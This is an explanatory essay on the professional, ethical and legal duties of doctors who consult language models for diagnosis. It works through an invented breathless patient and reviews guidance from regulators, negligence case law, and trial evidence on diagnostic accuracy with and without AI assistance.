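# Doctors consulting language models for diagnosis: professional duties and ethical norms

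## What doctors ask language models, and the duties that already bind them

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. Doctors now ask them clinical questions, including what could be wrong with a patient. A doctor who does so still has a doctor's duties to that patient. The profession, its regulators and the courts established most of those duties long before doctors could consult a chatbot, and most of the recent guidance on AI applies them to this new source of advice.

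### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

An invented patient, aged 46, sees a general practitioner (GP, a family doctor) after three weeks of breathlessness. The GP takes a history, asking when the trouble began, what brings it on, whether there is cough or pain, and what illnesses and medicines the patient has had. The GP then examines the patient, counting the pulse and breaths, measuring blood oxygen with a clip on the finger, listening to the chest and looking at the legs. The GP uses the findings to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's signs and symptoms. Asthma is at the top, and a pulmonary embolism is much lower. This is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, usually after forming in a leg vein and breaking loose. The GP estimates the chance of a clot at 1%, meaning that one in a hundred patients with this story would have one.

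The ranking should reflect how dangerous and treatable each condition is, as well as how likely it is. A clot in the lung can kill, and blood-thinning drugs treat it well, so a 1% chance of a clot may deserve more of the GP's attention than a 20% chance of a chest infection that will clear by itself.

Tests then change these probabilities, but the result depends heavily on the starting probability. D-dimer, a blood test for a breakdown product of clots, detects roughly 95% of clots in the lung but also comes back positive in about half of patients without one. Suppose 1,000 patients like the invented one take it. The test flags nine or ten of the ten who have a clot, and about 495 of the 990 who don't. A positive result therefore raises the chance of a clot only from 1% to about 2%, while a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. A GP who orders the test for all such patients must be ready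 to send half of them for a scan, which exposes them to radiation, and will find one clot for every fifty or so scans. Doctors cannot test everybody for everything, so it matters a great deal which diagnoses get onto the list and how high they rank.

### How a language model answers

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) gives doctors a plain account of how language models work. It comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the umbrella body of the boards that license American doctors. Developers feed books, articles and websites into a very large artificial neural network. This training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern its output, until it captures patterns of language and context. FSMB compares parameters to the neurons of a brain, though the connections between neurons would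 be a closer match. Further training on examples of good answers enables the network to reply to questions. It writes the reply a fragment of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next fragment is, given the question and the reply so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. Many current products also run a search first and add the results to the question.

Older decision aids work differently. Since around 2000, doctors have used the seven-item Wells score for suspected clots in the lung. Signs of a clot in the leg earn 3 points, as does the doctor's view that no other diagnosis is more likely. A fast pulse, recent surgery or bed rest, and an earlier clot earn 1.5 each, while coughing up blood and cancer earn 1 each. A clot counts as likely if the total is above 4. Any two doctors who enter the same findings get the same total, anyone can see which items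 produced it, and researchers have measured how often patients with a given total turn out to have a clot. But the score only helps assess how likely a clot in the lung is, and only when the doctor has already thought of one.

A language model will answer almost any question about a free-text description of a patient, including the open question of what might be wrong. Its main contribution to diagnosis is that it can suggest a condition the doctor left off the list of possible diagnoses or ranked too low to pursue. In the invented case, the GP types in a few lines about the patient and asks for a differential diagnosis. The model lists asthma first and a clot in the lung second.

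The clot's second place in the model's list is hard to interpret because the list gives no probabilities. A clot could rank second at 1%, the GP's estimate of its frequency, or at 15%. Doctors write up dramatic cases more readily than dull ones, and they are trained to consider the dangerous causes of breathlessness, so a model trained on what doctors write may rank a clot high for reasons that have little to do with how often GPs see one. Or the ranking may reflect a detail in the description that the GP overlooked.

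A model's wording gives little help in judging its reasons, because it is equally assured whether they are sound or not. That may well encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. A model picks probable next words rather than looking up facts, so it can also invent a plausible dose, symptom or journal article. The Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates the country's doctors, warns them of "inaccurate or fabricated information" in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026). The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) lists such invention, usually called hallucination, among the known risks of chatbots. A model that searches the literature before answering invents things less often, but it still can.

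Answers also vary. The model usually picks among likely fragments of text with some randomness, so the same question can produce a different list of possible diagnoses on a second try, and rephrasing it can change the list more. A GP who opens with "probable asthma, aged 46" gives the model different text to work from than one who opens with "three weeks of unexplained breathlessness" for the same patient.

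### The tools, and how many doctors use them

Doctors use language models through three kinds of product. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are open to anyone and receive only the patient information that the doctor types in. Specialised clinical tools are for health professionals. They typically search medical journals and guidelines and attach references to their answers. Models built into the patient record can use the notes, results and medicines already there, under a contract that the hospital or practice has signed. All three can run on the same underlying model, but they differ in the text it receives and in who, if anyone, has checked the product for clinical use.

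The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the most recent large set of American figures, from 1,692 physicians surveyed between 15 January and 2 February 2026. "Augmented" is the association's word for AI that assists a doctor. According to the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. That figure combines the 72% who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered, out of the 1,342 who answered the question. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%.

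These figures need some care because the physicians volunteered and reported on themselves, and the association lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 between the last two surveys. None of the figures separates out language models. "Assistive diagnosis" could include software that reads scans, while a doctor who asks a chatbot for the causes of breathlessness with a clear chest X-ray might well tick "summaries of medical research". The share of physicians who take diagnostic questions to a language model could be above or below 17%, though the sharp rise in research summaries suggests it is higher.

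The American Medical Association found that 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provides.

British GPs report less use. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises research that the college published in December 2025 with the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. The research found that 28% of GPs used AI tools and that 28% of those users, or about one GP in thirteen overall, used them to support clinical decisions. An earlier survey, reported by the GP magazine Pulse, found that a fifth of GPs used AI in clinical practice and that ChatGPT was the most popular tool.

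### The duties that were there already

FSMB bases its advice on four principles that have been used in medical ethics for decades. Beneficence, the duty to benefit the patient, gives the GP in the invented case a reason to ask the model, since the answer might save the one patient in a hundred. Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, applies both to missing a clot and to ordering a needless scan. Respect for autonomy means that a properly informed patient chooses what happens next. Guidance differs on how far it also requires disclosure, which means telling patients that a model had a part in their care. Justice requires fair treatment, which is harder to provide if a model works worse for some groups of patients because its training data held little about them.

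Doctors also have duties of confidentiality and competence. A GP who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot may be giving a company information that the patient shared in confidence. Confidentiality here conflicts directly with beneficence, because a fuller description tends to give the model more useful information. On competence, the General Medical Council's *Extracts from Good medical practice* requires British doctors to be competent in all aspects of their work, recognise the limits of their competence and keep up to date.

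The duty of competence covers both underuse and overuse of language models. FSMB cautions that doctors who underrate AI may deny patients tools that would help them, and that doctors who rely on it too much risk misdiagnosis and the loss of their own skill. The Medical Council of New Zealand does not expect doctors to be AI experts, but says they should know what a tool is designed for and its main capabilities and limitations, and should use AI only in areas where they could accurately interpret its output for the individual patient. Many doctors may not have had the chance to learn even this much. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training reported "a lot".

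### Duty of care and standard of care

The duty of care is a doctor's ethical and legal obligation to look after a patient with reasonable skill and attention, and it still applies when the doctor consults a language model. *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, confirms that all clinicians who use AI for care, diagnosis or treatment owe this duty. A court judges the doctor's conduct against the standard of care, which is the level of skill set by what competent colleagues would do.

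*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out two cases that English courts apply. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electro-convulsive therapy, which the hospital had given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital won because a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble died after a doctor did not come when the ward called her. The question was whether a competent doctor who had come could have decided against putting a tube into his airway. Experts disagreed, and the defence won again, but the House of Lords made clear that expert support is not enough if it has no logical basis. Judges very rarely reject expert opinion on that ground.

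Courts sometimes reject a medical decision that experts defend. In *Marriott* (1999), a GP had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital, and experts could point to how unlikely a serious complication was. Berz reads the case as showing that a small likelihood of serious harm can make a decision not to refer logically indefensible. So if a language model lists a clot as a possible diagnosis and the GP puts its likelihood at 1%, that low figure alone doesn't justify doing nothing. The GP's reasons for not acting must hold up, as they would have had to without the model.

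The American equivalent varies from state to state. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, restated it as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers in similar circumstances regard as competent (quoted in epocrates' *Malpractice*, 2025). Many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice, however, according to the abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025).

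These tests are largely untried on language models, and NHS Resolution notes that no case law has yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI. The closest guidance is a legal statement published in 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers. Clyde & Co reads it as saying that *Bolam* still applies, and that a professional who does not sufficiently understand a tool will have trouble showing that they used it with reasonable care. The statement does not bind any court, though another law firm, Mills & Reeve, expects it to influence how judges think. *Bolam* is also hard to apply here because it relies on the accepted practice of responsible doctors, and doctors have had very little time to develop one for language models. Until they do, written guidance is likely to carry more weight than usual.

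### Who has issued guidance, and with what force

A profession writes its own code of ethics. The association that adopts the code can usually do no more than expel a member who ignores it, which leaves the doctor free to practise. A regulator controls the register or the licence, so a doctor who seriously departs from its guidance may lose the right to work. Law, meaning statutes and court judgments, binds everyone and lets an injured patient claim damages. In practice the three overlap. A court will look at a regulator's guidance when it decides what reasonable care required, and Berz notes that a doctor who departs from established clinical guidelines needs an explanation to avoid an inference of negligence.

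New Zealand's regulator, the Medical Council, approved its guidance on 17 February 2026 and published it on 10 March. The guidance uses "must" for stricter duties and "should" for less strict ones. Before using AI in a patient's care, doctors *must* be satisfied that it is safe, suitable for that patient and clinically justified. They *should* check the accuracy of its output as far as is reasonably practicable.

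The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, has written no separate standard for AI. Its online resource, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, applies the existing standards in *Good medical practice* (2023), in effect since 30 January 2024, and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, not the Council, approves AI tools. The health service magazine HSJ (2026) reported that the Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025, two of which it investigated, and six more in the first half of 2026. These numbers are very small, and a complaint does not prove misuse, but doctors can already face their regulator over how they use AI.

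In the United States, state boards have the power to discipline doctors. FSMB's delegates adopted its document in April 2024 as advice to those boards, so it binds a doctor only to the extent that the doctor's board adopts it.

The American College of Physicians, a professional association for specialists in internal medicine with 163,000 members, has no such power. Its press release, *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026), announced its position paper on 31 August 2026. The paper's three guideposts are relationality, self-governance and competence. (The press release misprints the first as "Rationality".) Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) explains relationality as using AI in ways that preserve the bond between patient and physician, because AI cannot be accountable to a patient or come to appreciate what that patient values.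 It describes self-governance as physicians exercising independent judgment and looking for bias themselves, and competence as preventing the loss of diagnostic skill. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), most earlier work concentrated on how institutions should govern algorithms and said less about what an individual clinician owes a patient, which the ACP paper addresses.

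Two international texts have even less legal force. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) in October. It calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed doctor who reviews AI outputs before they affect care and keeps final authority over them. The World Health Organization released guidance on models that handle text, images and video in January 2024. Its announcement, *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024), describes more than 40 recommendations, which governments, technology companies and health care providers are free to ignore.

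The medical bodies agree that the doctor stays responsible for the decision. The GP in the invented case therefore knows who will answer for a missed clot, but has little guidance on how seriously to take a clot listed second. British GPs will have to wait for more specific help. In January 2026 the RCGP could find no national guidance written for the use of AI in general practice. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) followed on 10 September, but these are proposals to government, and ministers deferred their response.

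## Whether to consult a model, and which one

The GP in the invented case must first decide whether to consult a language model. A poor model could mislead the GP, but without a good one the GP might miss a diagnosis it would have suggested. How to weigh these risks depends on whether doctors diagnose better with a model's help, which researchers have only recently begun to measure on real patients.

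### Written cases and simulated patients

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early trial, found almost no benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 50 American physicians and gave each an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google, and the other half had only the usual resources. The physicians named their three leading diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 marked all of this, so sound reasoning earned credit as well as the right answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage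 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the data are consistent with either a small loss or a modest gain.

GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, but the researchers had refined their instructions to it over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own questions. Nine of the 25 physicians with access had used the product at most once before. The 92% comes from only three runs through the same six cases. Somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient and written down what mattered, which is a large part of a GP's work.

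In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested physicians who had to gather the history themselves. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, a program running on GPT-4o that answered only what they asked. In randomly chosen consultations, the physician also had an AI assistant that listened, displayed a running differential diagnosis and suggested further questions. At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. These included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When only the first diagnosis counted, the figures were 57% and 47.8%, a gap that could be due to chance. The three-diagnosis comparison is more relevant to a GP who worries about leaving a clot off the list.

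The gain of 12 points is probably larger than a GP could expect. The researchers chose 40 cases for their difficulty, and they barred the unaided physicians from looking anything up, which GPs routinely do. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Consultations with it took 10.7% longer, and it is unclear from the results whether physicians adopted some of its mistakes.

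The biggest gain came in diagnosing rare diseases. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients with a rare disease wait 6.2 years on average for a confirmed diagnosis. To shorten the wait, the researchers built a model called RaDaR and trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones written by other models. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five written cases from their own specialty, using either internet search alone or search plus RaDaR. Seventy-six finished, and accuracy was 21.44 percentage points higher with RaDaR.

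Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR through the past records of 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases, visit by visit, and let it list up to ten conditions each time. In 61% of the patients, it named the right disease before the doctors' notes first mentioned it. The average lead was 1.87 months, a small part of the 46 months that these patients had spent, on average, between their first symptoms and a doctor's first suspicion. About 40 of those months had passed before they reached one of the two specialist hospitals in the study. To save years, a model would have to be used earlier, in ordinary practices like the invented GP's.

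Two meta-analyses published in 2026 cautiously support consulting a model. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that clinicians with a model outperform clinicians without one on average, but that the effect varies widely and the risk of bias is substantial. Goh's other finding has also held up. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with a model than with conventional resources, but not better than the model alone. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians planned treatment for written cases, a different task from diagnosis. Their plans scored about 13 points out of 100 higher with an AI system than without it, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than the assisted plans. Several of the paper's authors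 work for the company behind the system. These results suggest that doctors leave much of a model's good advice unused.

Every one of these test cases had a disease to find. In general practice, most patients with a worrying symptom don't have the disease their doctor is worried about. A tool that put a clot near the top of every breathless patient's list of possible diagnoses would do very well on written cases about clots, but it would send hundreds of people for needless scans. The RaDaR records can't show how often the tool would have raised a false alarm either, because all 113 patients turned out to have a rare disease.

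### Real patients

The closest thing to a test in ordinary general practice comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics that a private company, Penda Health, runs in and around Nairobi. Patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o inside the patient record. It read the notes as the officer typed, without waiting for a question, and showed its advice with a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. Officers could ignore the advice.

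Between April and July 2025 the clinics enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. A panel of family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided which events counted. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not.

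In the researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjusting makes sense because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and under 9% of the other patients. But with fewer than 200 failures in total, neither the raw nor the adjusted figure is strong evidence.

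Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and the tool did not achieve that. Their adjusted results suggest five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. An effect of that size might still be worth having. The model cost about 4 US cents per consultation, so if it prevented one failure in every 200 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8 in model fees. Deaths and hospital admissions are rare in primary care, so researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to find out whether a tool like this reduces them.

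The notes improved more clearly. Reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate if the officer had used the tool (odds ratio 1.74). Some of that difference may reflect better notes rather than better diagnoses, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Many officers also did not follow its advice. The reviewers checked 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of the outputs as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but the officers had fully followed only 195. The reviewers judged 716 of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

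The independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. This finding rules out frequent serious harm but not rare harm.

A British GP should be careful when applying these results. The GP has far more training than a clinical officer, which leaves less for a model to add. On the other hand, only 1.5% of the Kenyan patients were over 55, and a British GP sees many older patients, whose illnesses are often harder to diagnose. Penda Health also audits its clinics regularly, so care there may already have been better than average.

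Together, the trials suggest that access to a model can help doctors name the right disease in hard written or simulated cases, particularly rare ones, but none has shown that patients end up healthier. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, said in July 2026 that there was "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems improves patient outcomes (interviewed in Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) also describes the effects as uncertain. The trials of general models used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, so these trials are better evidence of how doctors use advice than of how good the advice now is.

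### What to know about a tool before using it

A doctor who decides to consult a model needs to know which uses it is approved for. Approval means that the doctor's hospital, practice or regulator has checked the tool and allowed it for particular clinical uses. A practice that has approved a model for writing up consultations has not thereby approved it for suggesting diagnoses, even if the same model does both.

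The doctor should also know whom the developers tested the model on. Agweyu and colleagues point out that most training data come from rich countries and may fit Kenyan diseases and clinics poorly, which is why AI Consult's instructions referred to Kenya's national guidelines. The Spanish assistant draws on more than 1,000 guidelines that Spanish medical associations accept, so a GP in Leeds could reasonably wonder how many of them match British ones.

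A model's references guard against invention only as well as the search that found them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation by 18 medical experts of models that look up medical texts before answering. Only 21.8% of the passages that the search returned were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. With the search switched on, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually sound fell from 68% to 62%. An improved search helped weaker models but not the two strongest. A doctor therefore has reason to open the articles listed under an answer, but the list alone is not a reason to believe it.

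Using an unapproved tool puts the doctor at risk as well as the patient. In the UK and the EU, a diagnostic device needs a UKCA or CE mark, and Berz argues that using a device without one is strong evidence of a breach of the duty of care. Many chatbots fall outside this system because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that it had no oversight of AI Consult. A GP who uses an unmarked chatbot may therefore break no rule about devices, but nobody has checked the chatbot for that use, and the GP alone must justify the choice.

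Approval does not prove that a tool works well. Berz notes that a CE or UKCA mark gives doctors much less assurance than a drug licence, which a manufacturer gets only after trials that meet clear standards of safety and efficacy.

### General models against specialised clinical ones

Two studies in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether specialised clinical tools, which sound like the responsible choice, give better answers. Few people had tested this until recently.

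Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models in June 2026. The revised version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, and the two clinical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

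Those benchmarks are weak evidence because the questions and answers may have been in the general models' training data, and a panel of three AI models marked the responses. One peer reviewer of the first version, whose report appears in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), found "fundamental flaws" in the design and the conclusions. The researchers then added 100 real questions from physicians. Three blinded physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, and the general models again scored higher. Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that this was the most convincing part of the study, though Ghassemi added that such ratings favour models that write fluently. OpenEvidence has asked the journal to retract the paper and alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric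 Oermann, the senior researcher, stands by the results and says that the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 and had 149 American physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence ranked first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, the percentage of comparisons it won exceeded the percentage it lost by 24.7 points.

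OpenEvidence's lead is real but less decisive than it sounds. On accuracy, physicians preferred it to GPT-5.5, the weakest rival, in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and saw no difference in 40%. Agreement between physicians grading the same pair of answers was only modest after correction for chance. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself and paid the graders. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the task. Feng and colleagues did check for some obvious biases. OpenEvidence still led among graders who had no account with it, but its lead on HealthBench questions was smaller, at 14.1 points for accuracy.

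The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that Vishwanath and colleagues took their real questions from a hospital's own version of ChatGPT, while Feng's came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool physicians had originally asked did better. That would make sense if doctors already send each tool the sort of question it handles well. Rodman told Spichak that he does this, using OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

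Neither study shows which tool leads GPs to better diagnoses, because both graded the tools' answers rather than the doctors using them. Most of the questions in Feng's set were not about diagnosis, and the most common theme was treatments and their side effects. There is no good evidence that tools labelled "clinical" give better answers to open questions about what might be wrong with a patient. The label may still matter for other reasons, such as who has checked the tool and where the patient's details go.

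### Whether doctors have a duty to use a model

The rules described so far concern when a doctor may use a model, but some lawyers have argued that doctors will one day have to use one. Michael Froomkin and colleagues wrote in 2019, in a passage that Berz quotes, that "once a machine is demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians," malpractice law will require its use in some areas of diagnosis. They worried that such a duty would lead doctors to rely too heavily on machines.

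Their prediction follows from how the standard of care works. Doctors have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable changes as better precautions appear. Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or B < PL. The formula is not part of English law, but English judges weigh similar factors. Asking a model takes a few minutes, and a missed clot can kill. If the model catches even a few clots that doctors miss, the burden of asking looks small relative to the expected harm, and a doctor who doesn't ask looks careless.

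Berz replies that a duty can't rest on statistics alone. P is the hardest term in the formula, and the doctor usually doesn't know it for a particular patient. In the invented case, P is the chance that the patient has a clot, that the GP alone would miss it, and that the model would make the GP look for it. The chance of a clot is 1%, but nobody has measured the rest for GPs and language models. Suppose that for one in ten patients with a clot, the GP alone would miss it but would look for it after consulting the model. The GP would then have to consult the model on 1,000 patients with the same risk to catch one extra clot. At two minutes each, that would take 33 hours, not counting the needless tests. If the rate were one in two, it would take about seven hours, and the case for a duty would be much stronger.

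Berz also argues that a tool better than the average doctor may be no better than a particular doctor, so a patient who sues would have to show that the tool was superior for that patient in that doctor's hands. This argument is weaker than it looks, because negligence law deliberately holds all doctors to a common standard, whatever their individual talent. It would be odd if a below-average doctor, who has the most to gain from a good tool, could cite the lack of a personal comparison as a reason not to use it. The individual comparison does matter for causation, the separate question of whether using the tool would have changed what happened.

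Berz proposes that doctors have a duty to use a tool only when a regulator has approved it, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and doctors have the information they need to judge it. In England the endorsing body could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments and devices work and are worth their cost, or one of the medical royal colleges. The proposal would move much of the work of evaluating tools from individual doctors to institutions that have the staff and data to do it.

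The information requirement has two stages, one before a doctor uses the tool and one after it produces an answer:

- *Pre-deployment transparency* means that the doctor can find out what the tool is for, what data its developers trained it on and where it performs badly.
- *Post-deployment interpretability* means that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it gave this answer for this patient. Berz gives the example of a tool that reports a cancer risk of 0.72. The doctor can do little with the bare number. It becomes useful if the screen also shows which features of the lump raised the risk, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data.

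The first stage supports a duty to use the tool, but a doctor could have a duty to follow its answer only after the second. Where a body like NICE has endorsed a tool and the information is available, Berz would expect the doctor to use it or explain why not. A good reason might be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was built for, or that the patient refused after a proper explanation, but general unease would not be enough.

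Berz's article sets generative models aside, so applying its framework to a chatbot extends it. A general chatbot does badly at the first stage, since it has no defined group of patients and its maker publishes little about the training data. It appears to do well at the second because it will give reasons for any answer on request, but Bokov and colleagues note that these reasons can be after-the-fact justifications for an answer the model reached in another way. The reasons can still help a GP spot a bad answer. If the model gives a recent operation as its reason for suggesting a clot, and the patient has had no operation, the GP knows to distrust the answer.

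Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that they are effective. A sceptic could therefore ask why a model with equally good trials should also have to explain its answers, as the second stage requires. The best reason is that a drug is the same substance for every patient, while a model writes a new answer each time and some of the answers are wrong. An explanation gives the doctor a chance to spot the wrong ones. This reason holds only if doctors do spot them, which experiments can test by deliberately giving doctors bad advice.

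### The radiologist who leaves the tool off

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement accepts that a professional could be negligent for not using AI. Its example at paragraph 67, as reported by Clyde & Co, is a radiologist with access to an AI system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. The radiologist might face criticism for not using it, especially if the decision does not stand up to logical analysis, the test from *Bolitho*. Under *Bolam*, the radiologist would still have a defence if a responsible body of radiologists also worked without the system and could give sensible reasons.

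Finding tumours on scans fits Berz's conditions better than consulting a chatbot does, because it is a single task. Researchers can count how many cancers a system finds and misses, and a hospital can check the results against later biopsies. There is no such score for a chatbot's suggestions about what might be wrong with a breathless patient. Only about one British GP in thirteen was using AI to support clinical decisions in the Royal College's 2025 research, so a GP who doesn't consult a language model would have little difficulty finding a responsible body of opinion that supports the choice.

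That could change quickly. Berz expects that as a tool becomes part of ordinary competent practice, custom may replace formal endorsement as the source of the duty. Even then, an injured patient would have to prove what the model would have advised. A language model's answers vary, and Clyde & Co points out that proof may be difficult if nobody can reproduce the output.

### Patients on both sides of the argument

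Berz's framework protects doctors from blame for ignoring a tool that nobody has properly vetted. But if the tool was in fact good, the patients of doctors who ignored it are worse off. A person with a rare disease may wait six years for a diagnosis that a model no institution had yet endorsed might have suggested in the first. Endorsement takes time, and by the time an institution has evaluated one version of a model, its maker may have withdrawn it.

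The strongest reason for accepting some of this loss is that good averages can hide harm to particular groups. Suppose that doctors diagnose 85% of 1,000 patients correctly, whatever their background, and that a tool diagnoses 90% correctly. 100 of the patients belong to a minority that the training data hardly covered, and the tool is right for 92% of the majority but only 72% of the minority. It then diagnoses 50 more patients correctly than the doctors do, with 63 more in the majority and 13 fewer in the minority. A duty based on the average would oblige doctors to use the tool even for minority patients, whom they would diagnose more accurately themselves. Berz objects that such a duty sacrifices the few for the many.

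The objection justifies an exception only for the patients whom a tool serves badly, which Berz's list of excuses already allows. It gives doctors no reason to withhold the tool from the other 900. Doctors without a tool may also treat some groups worse than others, so the fair comparison is between assisted and unaided care within the same group. Developers rarely publish that comparison. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that AI Consult's effect differed by sex or age group, but with so few failures they could have missed a real difference.

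Negligence law sets a minimum, and a doctor's ethical duty to benefit the patient goes beyond it. A GP may therefore have a good ethical reason to consult an imperfect model about a puzzling patient, even if negligence law does not require it. The reason is strongest when the diagnosis is uncertain, a missed disease would be serious, and the GP has the time and knowledge to judge the model's answer. It is weak when the GP already has a clear explanation that fits the findings, because the model can then do little except add unlikely alternatives.

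### The choice in the invented case

Suppose the GP's practice has a language model built into the patient record and approved for suggesting diagnoses. The GP also has a general chatbot on a phone, which may well be the stronger model.

The GP may use the approved tool, provided they know what it is for and can judge its output on breathlessness. There is also a fairly good case that they should use it, because three weeks of breathlessness in a 46-year-old has many possible causes, including a clot that could be fatal, and the GP's ranking of them is a guess from a short consultation. The main risk is that the model will put a clot near the top for every patient like this one, so the GP should treat its suggestion as a prompt to reassess the patient, not as a reason in itself to order a scan.

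On Berz's view, the GP has no duty to consult the model. The tool meets the condition of approval, but no national body has endorsed it for this purpose, and the GP probably can't find out how well it works for patients like this one. If the GP doesn't consult it and the patient dies of a clot, a court will ask whether a competent GP would have considered a clot and tested for it. GPs had that duty before language models existed, and they can assess the risk of a clot without one by using the Wells score, which is free.

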